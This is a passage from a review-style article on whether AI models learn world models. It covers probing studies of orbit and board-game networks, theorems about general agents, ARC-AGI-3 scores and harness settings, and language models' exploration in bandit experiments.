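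The trained networks seem to group positions partly by which moves are legal. The transformer was less likely to tell two different boards apart when they had the same legal moves (0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves). When networks fine-tuned to write out the whole board got it wrong, the legal moves on the board they wrote often exactly matched those of the true board. One would expect this from training that rewards only legal moves, since two boards that allow the same moves call for the same prediction.

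Yet the networks had learned something useful about the board. When trained to predict which player had more discs, the transformer reached 96 per cent accuracy if it had previously been trained on moves and 75 per cent if it had not. So a low score on the probe does not mean that a network will do badly on every new task that depends on the state. It also does not contradict the earlier finding that the board can be read from inside such networks using probes.

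### Bins, noise and a shorter memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit network's failure to three design choices, one of which is the use of 7,000 bins. An untrained network treats neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols and has to learn from the data which ones are close together in space. Liu and colleagues took the vectors that represent the bins in the trained network and looked for a direction that matched the real coordinate. The best fit had a fairly high R² of about 0.86, but in the recovered coordinates a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from blurred positions.

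More training data improves the map. In a simpler one-dimensional problem, the error followed 1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network feeds its own predictions back in as input, small errors grow until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins limit this growth by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to recover from slightly wrong input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size.

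Even then, the network didn't learn Newton's law. It could look back over 100 positions, which is enough to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. Newton's method needs only two:

> next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The acceleration comes from gravity at the current position. When Liu and colleagues cut the network's window to two positions, a linear probe could read the force from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the long window. The dimensions of the ellipse were easier to read with the long window, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the short one.

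The network with the long window also made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the most accurate network would therefore have chosen the one that used Kepler's method over the one that used Newton's. This weakens the hope that prediction alone will lead a network to the underlying law.

The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, so the earlier failure was not a limit of the architecture. But it gives little reason to expect the same of general-purpose models, because Liu and colleagues chose the two-position window already knowing the law they wanted the model to learn. Two positions are enough only because every simulated planet orbits a sun of the same mass. The masses varied in the original experiment, so the network would have needed at least a third position to work out how strongly each star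 pulls. Liu and colleagues call their assumptions minimal, which is fair compared with building in the equations. However, a language model couldn't work from only the last two words, and nobody knows the right window for most of what people write about.

### Whether fine-tuning erased the evidence

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network's weights and trained only a linear probe on its activity. On 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data, the probe's predictions of the force had a 0.91 correlation with the true values. The same kind of probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the accuracy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

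The fine-tuning data seem to be the reason. The star had the same mass in every example, and the network could fit these few examples without using some of what it had represented. Fine-tuning weakened its representations of speed and distance. In a simulation of supernovae, fine-tuning misled in the opposite direction, by making the network look as if it had learned the physics beforehand. The frozen network contained almost no usable information about energy (a correlation of about 0.2), but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71.

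These results weaken the claim that the orbit network had learned nothing like a force. They also suggest that Liu and colleagues relied too much on the vectors for the bins, which are only the network's input, since later layers can work out positions more accurately. But the frozen probe had an average error of about 25 per cent, so it recovered only an approximation to Newton's law. And anyone who uses such a network for a new task will probably fine-tune it. If fine-tuning destroys what the network had learned about forces, the user will get bad forces, just as if the network had never learned them.

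### Adding structure by hand

Later work suggests that extra structure helps, even when the bins are kept. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and next-token training, but also trained the network to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's forecasts of position improved, even though it didn't use the extra output when forecasting. For videos of pendulums, the researchers built in the general form of the equations of motion and let the network learn the details. Over 400 steps, the average error in a simple pendulum's angle fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

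Some networks learn physical regularities without such help. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that five of six video models, trained only to predict images, reproduced all three tiers of physical laws in its tests when given two seconds of history. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on unfamiliar scenes that the pretrained models could handle. Broad pretraining may therefore do some of what Liu and colleagues did by hand.

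Building a simulator into an agent doesn't guarantee that the simulator is accurate either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined agents including DreamerV3 on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of one agent, TD-MPC2, that were trained on reward and made it plan with its world model alone. When it had learned from images, its performance on the pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart dropped sharply, because the removed parts had been making up for a poor model.

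### Two accounts of arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of what ordinary training on text produces, because it has exact rules and nobody builds them into a language model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the parts of four language models, including Llama 3 and the older GPT-J, that do arithmetic, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active when the answer lies between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range a more likely output. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Only a combination of these heuristics can give the answer. For example, a heuristic for answers between 150 and 180 and another for answers ending in 8 together leave only 158, 168 and 178.

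In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of its arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91 per cent of these to a recognisable heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. More heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

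Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied nearly the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and found something closer to an algorithm. The models represent a number as a position on a straight line and on several circles, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps around. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the models combine the rotations, much like adding hours on a clock. On the ten-step circle, 7 + 8 means starting at 7 and moving forward 8 steps, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. The other circles and the line supply the rest of the answer.

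To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced its internal activity for a number with values calculated from the fitted shape. This had 86 per cent of the effect of restoring the real activity, compared with 37 per cent for a polynomial with the same number of terms. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and the helix explained division and some other tasks less well.

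The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Viewed in isolation, a neuron that responds to the circle with ten steps would look like a rule about answers ending in 5. So the heuristics for addition may partly be pieces of the clock, although those for multiplication and division may be only heuristics. Having an algorithm doesn't make a model reliable, since GPT-J got about a fifth of these two-digit additions wrong. Both studies also looked at small models that had to answer at once, whereas a current model can write out the sum column by column or use a calculator.

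### Laws that a model writes down

A language model can do the same with physics by running experiments and writing the law as a program. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that reverse periodically. A model chooses where to place test particles, receives noisy measurements of their paths and can revise its ideas over several rounds. It then submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. The model passes if the program's error is below 10 per cent and another language model, using a marking scheme written by experts, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

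Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once in five attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed eight. GPT-5.4 passed only one, so this ability improved quickly between versions. Both stronger models did worst on worlds with hidden structure, such as unseen particles or extra dimensions.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed in fewer worlds than Opus. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, while its explanations stopped improving after about four. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. A wrong law with well-chosen numbers can fit every path measured so far, just as constant acceleration fits the fall of every stone dropped from a tower.

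## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

A wrong law can go unnoticed as long as it is used only to predict cases similar to the data that suggested it. The error is more likely to show when an agent pursues many different goals, because some goal will eventually depend on the part that is wrong. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind formalize this intuition. Roughly, they show that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have a fairly accurate world model, however its developers built or trained it.

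The theorems do not show whether any language model succeeds that widely. ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzles in which GPT-6 Astra kept its notes, comes close to testing this. The top score rose from below 1 per cent in March 2026 to 100 per cent in November, though how much of the rise came from better models is disputed.

### How choices between goals reveal a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and any state can be reached from any other by some sequence of actions. The town with six junctions meets these conditions. It would fail the last one if a street ended in a pit, because a car that fell in could never reach the other junctions again.

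The agent receives goals made of sub-goals, such as "go to C, then to F, then back to A". The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the researchers' example, a robot has to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if it meets this condition for every goal up to depth n:

> P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

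Here δ is a form of regret, the shortfall from what the best policy achieves. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, this agent has to achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. The condition doesn't restrict how the agent works, and an agent can meet it while failing at goals that nobody could achieve.

A level crossing on the street from B to C can illustrate how the agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities. On each attempt, a driver gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise has to turn back. A questioner wants to find that probability without asking for it. She tells the driver to make ten attempts, returning to B after each. Before setting off, the driver must choose whether to win by getting through at most r times or by getting through more than r times.

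If r is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance of success. If r is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A driver who always chooses well will therefore switch between r = 6 and r = 7, and the questioner can infer from this that the probability of getting through is between about 64 and 74 per cent. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to between about 69.4 and 70.4 per cent. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, she can fill in the whole table of transition probabilities. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need access to the driver's internal state.

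A driver who is slightly worse than the best may switch a little early or late, because near the switching point the two options have almost the same chance. The estimate is then less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most:

> |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices. For the level crossing, with P = 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

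| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Making the goals about 100 times as deep cuts the limit on the error to a tenth. The right-hand column is surprising because even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it achieves that rate on deep enough goals. For agents close to the best, the error shrinks faster than the table suggests, which is why 100 attempts were enough to estimate the crossing so precisely.

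Real agents are unlikely to meet the condition for every goal, so the researchers also tested agents that didn't. They generated a random world with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on recordings of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

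### What the theorem does not cover

Short-sighted agents are an exception, because an agent that has to achieve its goal with its next action only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A driver at B who wants to be at C on the next move will turn east whether the crossing is open 70 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, as long as no other turn is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

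The model can also be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose the crossing fails dangerously once in 100 attempts. For a perfect agent and a depth of 101, the formula allows an error of 0.014, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of failure. So a model in which the failure never happens would satisfy the theorem, even though that failure might be the only event a safety engineer cares about.

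The word "contain" in the title means only that the information is present in the agent's choices. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show the agent stores a map or uses one to plan. Ruth would pass if her list of memorised answers were long enough. The goals in the proof are also very nearly questions about probabilities, so an agent that handles them well comes close to knowing the probabilities by definition. Both points make the theorem less useful in the dispute over maps and heuristics than its title suggests. Its main value is in implying that an agent with a poor model of its world must do badly at some long goals, no matter how good it looks on the short ones.

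An agent with a good model can also fail the condition if it plans badly, as when Max turns towards C out of habit. The questioner would then underestimate what he knows.

### When the world changes instead of the goal

All of this assumes a fixed world, whereas brittleness mostly concerns worlds that change. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a theorem for that case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

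A hotel porter might decide each morning whether to hand out umbrellas. He can't see the sky from his desk, only the street, which is usually wet when it rains. Records of wet streets and rainy days alone would not show which causes the other. As long as nothing changes, the direction of cause makes no difference to the porter's decisions. Then the council starts washing the street every morning. A porter who knows that rain makes streets wet, and not the reverse, will stop relying on what he sees, but one who has learned only that the two go together will hand out umbrellas even when it's sunny.

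Street washing is an intervention, an outside change to one part of the system. Richens and Everitt require the agent to cope with a large set of them, including random mixtures. After each intervention σ, its expected utility has to be within δ of the best:

> E[U | agent's policy, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ

They show that anyone who knows the agent's policy for every such change can reconstruct an approximate causal model, meaning which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. As in the driver example, they vary the mixture of interventions to find the point where the agent's decision flips. If δ is zero, the model is exact. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, so the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret.

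The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, as the porter's umbrellas don't affect the weather, so it excludes most of what agents do. It also assumes that the agent knows about each change and has a separate policy for it, as if someone had told the porter about the street washing, so it doesn't address how an agent discovers a change. The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems, because in some finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

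Together, the two results imply that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, as Richens and colleagues point out. So a language model that has handled a hundred different tasks in one company's software may have an accurate model of how that software behaves and still make mistakes after an update, because experience with varied tasks does not replace experience with varied conditions.

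### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though many games allow only some of these actions. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

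The designers left words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They allowed only ideas they consider common to all people, for example that objects persist, things can be inside other things, and some objects pursue goals. They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the test's standard numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. For ARC-AGI-3 it therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial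 models and half for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and nobody explained the games to them. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The human baseline for a level is the upper median of the number of actions taken by everyone who completed it on a first attempt. With four or five finishers, that is the third-lowest count.

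A model's score for a level depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline:

> level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent, but the foundation stops a run at five times the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model can earn a little extra for beating the baseline, but its score for a game cannot exceed the share of levels it has completed.

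This scoring method rewards learning quickly more than finishing the game. A model that completes the first three of five levels as efficiently as the baseline player gets 40 per cent, while a model that finishes the whole game in twice as many actions gets 25 per cent. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to work out the rules.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March, it announced that humans score 100 per cent. People can solve every game, but the figure does not describe a typical person's score, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the true average is surely below 100 per cent.

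### From below 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize reported a score of 0.26 per cent for frontier AI. Its paper lists four models, with scores from 0.10 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 0.50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for the next versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. These two models worked out the laws of several invented physical worlds in the DiscoverPhysics experiments, so they probably have at least some ability to learn unfamiliar rules.

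By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. Still puzzled by the low score, OpenAI examined the attempts and blamed much of the problem on the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves.

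OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while Sol produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

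ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores use one standard setup, with no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It had also warned from the start against treating results on the public games as progress, because those games are easier and developers can prepare for them. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains a threefold difference between two runs of the same model on the same games.

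In September ARC Prize began publishing scores from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter". According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the adapter preserves its reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done. On the private games, Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

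The scores also depended on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning effort helped a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, probably because much of the extra effort in the standard runs went into recovering conclusions that Astra had already reached but not written down. In the standard runs, maximum effort also cost less than medium effort, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

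Other developers caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 in November. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on 17 November. A model can score 100 per cent without matching the baseline on every level, because credit for beating it on one level can make up for a shortfall on another.

On 4 December ARC Prize released its results for the year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard-harness scores, which put the models in a different order:

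| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The OpenAI and Google models used an adapter for the scores in the right-hand column, and Fable presumably did too. Gemini loses almost half its score when it has to rely on its own notes, while Fable loses about a sixth. The standard harness is a good test of which model is best at writing down what it has learned.

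### A better model or a better memory

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives one interpretation of the September results, but the evidence supports only part of it.

Memory limits clearly hid some ability. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. With this help, the model could evidently perceive the grid and work out what to do. But on another game it scored 0.0 per cent either way, and the ARC Prize Foundation concluded that harnesses people design around a few known games don't carry over to unknown ones.

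The adapter contains no strategies for the games, only the model's own earlier reasoning, so Astra learned whatever it knew about a game by playing it. Human testers also remember their thoughts between moves, and they would have done terribly if they had forgotten them after each key press. The adapter score therefore seems the fairer measure of whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules, though the standard score is more useful for comparing models on identical terms.

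Memory alone is not enough for a high score. In May the foundation adapted OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, to the public games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records a score of only 5.2 per cent. In July GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and compaction, scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, less than OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the harder private games with similar help. Scores without an adapter also rose, from 0.5 per cent in March to 81.2 per cent for Fable. Better memory accounts for a large part of some individual scores, but most of the rise over the year must have come from better models.

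Astra's notes are more direct evidence. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and using its own shorthand to track the state and plan. A player who had only a sense of which button tends to help would have no use for such notes.

This ability is still largely confined to the strongest models. ARC Prize's results for October and November include Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55. The last two had scored 78.1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. So a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples it is given and very poor at finding one when it has to choose its own experiments. The headlines about Astra may not apply to a small model deployed to save money.

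### How far success in small games extends

It is harder to say what near-perfect scores imply about the world outside the games. These games were built to be learnable. [That every one has a winning move, a fixed set of controls and a solution that two ordinary people found within half an hour is a guarantee that few real decisions come with.]

In these games, the state changes only when the player acts, and most of it is visible on the grid, so they are close to the idealized environments of the DeepMind theorems. But winning a game shows success at only one goal per level, while the theorems require success at many goals in the same environment. A winning player may therefore still be wrong about every mechanism that the solution didn't need.

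Marcus, who welcomed Astra's symbolic notes, expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and the best performance where a computer can check the answer. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. That matters because the ARC Prize Foundation had warned that a developer could train a model on many imitation games, and OpenAI has had the 25 public games since March. The private games protect against this only partly. They differ from the published ones, but a model that had practised on enough imitations might have learned how this style of game tends to work.

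Even so, that kind of practice would not give a model the rules of a particular private game. The model would still have to find them, and in fewer moves than most people need. The claim that language models cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment fairly summarized the scores in March 2026, but it is now false for the strongest models in small, rule-governed worlds. Tests built from real work are needed to show whether these models can do the same where the rules are vague or where there is no guarantee that winning is possible.

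### World models written as programs

A model can also write the rules of its environment as a program. An agent can run the program to test a plan before it makes a move, which it can't do with notes. In DreamTeam, an entry on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, six agents with fixed roles share a set of files and an executable world model, which they build and revise as they play.

Keeping written records can make up for much of what a model lacks in raw ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game with short batches of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. These files remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model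 to hold. The network's weights are not trained on the test games, so everything the system learns about them is in the conversation or the files.

The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the files alone don't explain the result. Unlike the commercial models in ARC Prize's official tests, the system was built specifically for the competition, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

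A program can be read and compared with the true rules, which is much harder to do with a network's weights. In a November 2026 study of game models written by language models, most of the candidate programs ran, but only 28 of the 134 valid ones (about one in five) matched the reference exactly. Exact agreement is a strict standard, because a program can fail it over a position that hardly ever occurs in play. But the fact that a program runs is little evidence that its rules are right. A digital map of the six-junction town with one street missing would load without an error and give good directions for most trips.

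Work on World Agent, from September 2026, found that checking causal relations was the weakest point. The porter needed causal knowledge when the council began to wash the street, and Richens and Everitt showed that it is necessary for coping with changed conditions. Causal errors are also the kind that replaying old records is least likely to expose. A program that treated the wet street as the cause of the rain would agree with every morning on record. To catch the mistake, somebody has to wet the street on a dry day and see what the program predicts. Such a test takes a moment in a game but may be impossible in a hospital or a war.

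## Errors in choosing and sensitivity to small changes

Max can have a perfect map and still turn towards C out of habit. Researchers have looked for this kind of error in language models by using problems with hardly any world to model, so that a bad result must come mostly from the choice itself. In a common one, the player repeatedly picks between options with unknown payoffs.

### Two car parks

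Suppose Max delivers to the station every day and has time to try one of two car parks. He finds a space in the Square on 60 per cent of days and in the Market on 40 per cent, but he doesn't know these figures, and each day he learns only about the car park he tried. This is a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and each option is an arm. Trying an arm to learn about it is exploration, and choosing the arm that looks best so far is exploitation. If μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, the regret after T turns is:

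> regret = T × μ* − expected total payoff

Every visit to the Market therefore adds 0.2 to Max's regret.

Suppose he tries each car park once and from then on always picks the one with the better record. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent chance that the Square is full on his first visit and the Market has a space. The Square's average is then zero. The Market's average can fall but never back to zero, so he will never return to the Square. In these cases he misses about 20 spaces in 100 days and 200 in 1,000. If he instead tries each car park 50 times before he settles, the exploration costs him 10 spaces, and he has only about a 2 per cent chance of settling on the wrong one. The average regret is:

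| Days | One visit to each | 50 visits to each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | at least 32 | 14 |
| 10,000 | at least 320 | 53 |

Exploration pays only if enough time remains to use what it reveals, which makes short tests hard to interpret.

A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", does better than either plan. A common version gives each arm the score

> average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

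where t is the number of turns so far and n is how often the player has tried that arm. The player then picks the arm with the highest score. The second term is large for arms with few tries and infinite for an untried arm, so the player tries everything once and later returns to neglected arms from time to time. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of time.

### Language models that settle too early

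In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among buttons with different chances of paying out. In the harder version, one of five buttons paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. In more than 60 per cent of 500-turn runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button altogether after the early turns. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing every button about equally often throughout.

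Only one of the 32 prompt variations the researchers tried worked well. It combined a hint to explore, written reasoning, and a summary of how often GPT-4 had pressed each button and what it had earned on average. With this prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as a standard algorithm over 200 turns. The same prompt failed without the summary, which outside software calculated. As with the ARC-AGI-3 harness, much of the difficulty was in keeping records.

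In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why models fail. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, for 50 turns with 5, 10 or 20 buttons. The most common failure was greediness, in which a model favours the best of the few buttons it has tried so far. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40 per cent of them on average, and the larger two tried 65 per cent. The models tried almost no new buttons after the first ten turns. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent.

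The smallest model also tended to copy earlier choices. When the researchers gave it invented histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, it chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when that button gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that copying comes from the initial training on text, which is plausible because continuing a pattern often predicts what comes next.

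To separate knowing from doing, they asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score and then act on the scores. Its calculations picked out the right button 87 per cent of the time. But when they did, it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent.)

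By the researchers' definitions, these two choices can differ only when an untried button has the highest score. So most of this "knowing-doing gap" is the model failing to press a new button after calculating that it is the best choice. A model that never tries a certain button repeats the error on every later turn, so the percentages may reflect a few persistent omissions rather than hundreds of separate mistakes. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it came close to UCB.

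Reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, using the payoffs as rewards, and this lowered both models' regret. The smallest model's coverage of the buttons rose by 12 per cent. Its share of copied choices fell from 70 to 35 per cent in histories with little repetition, but it still copied often when the history was very repetitive. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised coverage from 50 to 70 per cent. Training helped more in noughts and crosses, where the smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75 (1 would mean winning every game), though it needed a list of the legal moves to do so well.

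These were small models, and 50 turns are too few for 20 buttons, as the researchers acknowledge. The two larger models had less regret than UCB in the 20-button test because UCB was still exploring when the test ended.

### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a retest on newer models. In its experiment, each of four buttons lights up red or green. One shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some temporarily blocked, and then has to name the one that favours red. If the first press shows red, the probability that this is the right button rises from 25 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5 per cent. If it shows green, the probability falls to about 6 per cent.

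A perfect player wins 67.8 per cent of these games. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61 per cent, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

Button presses provided only information, so the researchers could separate losses caused by pressing uninformative buttons from losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from uninformative presses by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model gathered evidence less well than people, and that difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

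In this game, GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what earlier presses had shown. This differs from the greediness that Schmied and colleagues found. The most useful press here is always the available button that already looks most likely, so a greedy player would gather evidence perfectly. In both experiments, models used the evidence they had better than they chose what evidence to collect.

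The newest models seem to have improved on both counts. GPT-6 Astra used so few moves in ARC Prize's games that it is unlikely to explore badly. In September 2026 it also won NetHack, a long and unforgiving dungeon game. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) says he chose the game because a model can describe its dangers well and then fail to apply what it knows. Astra wrote its own harness, had access to the game's source code, and won on its third attempt after 37,140 turns. Three attempts are too few to show how often it would win, but a player that regularly ignored its own conclusions would probably not survive that long. Nobody seems to have rerun the bandit tests on models of this generation, so it is unclear whether they still choose greedily.

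### Changed names, changed numbers and small kiwis

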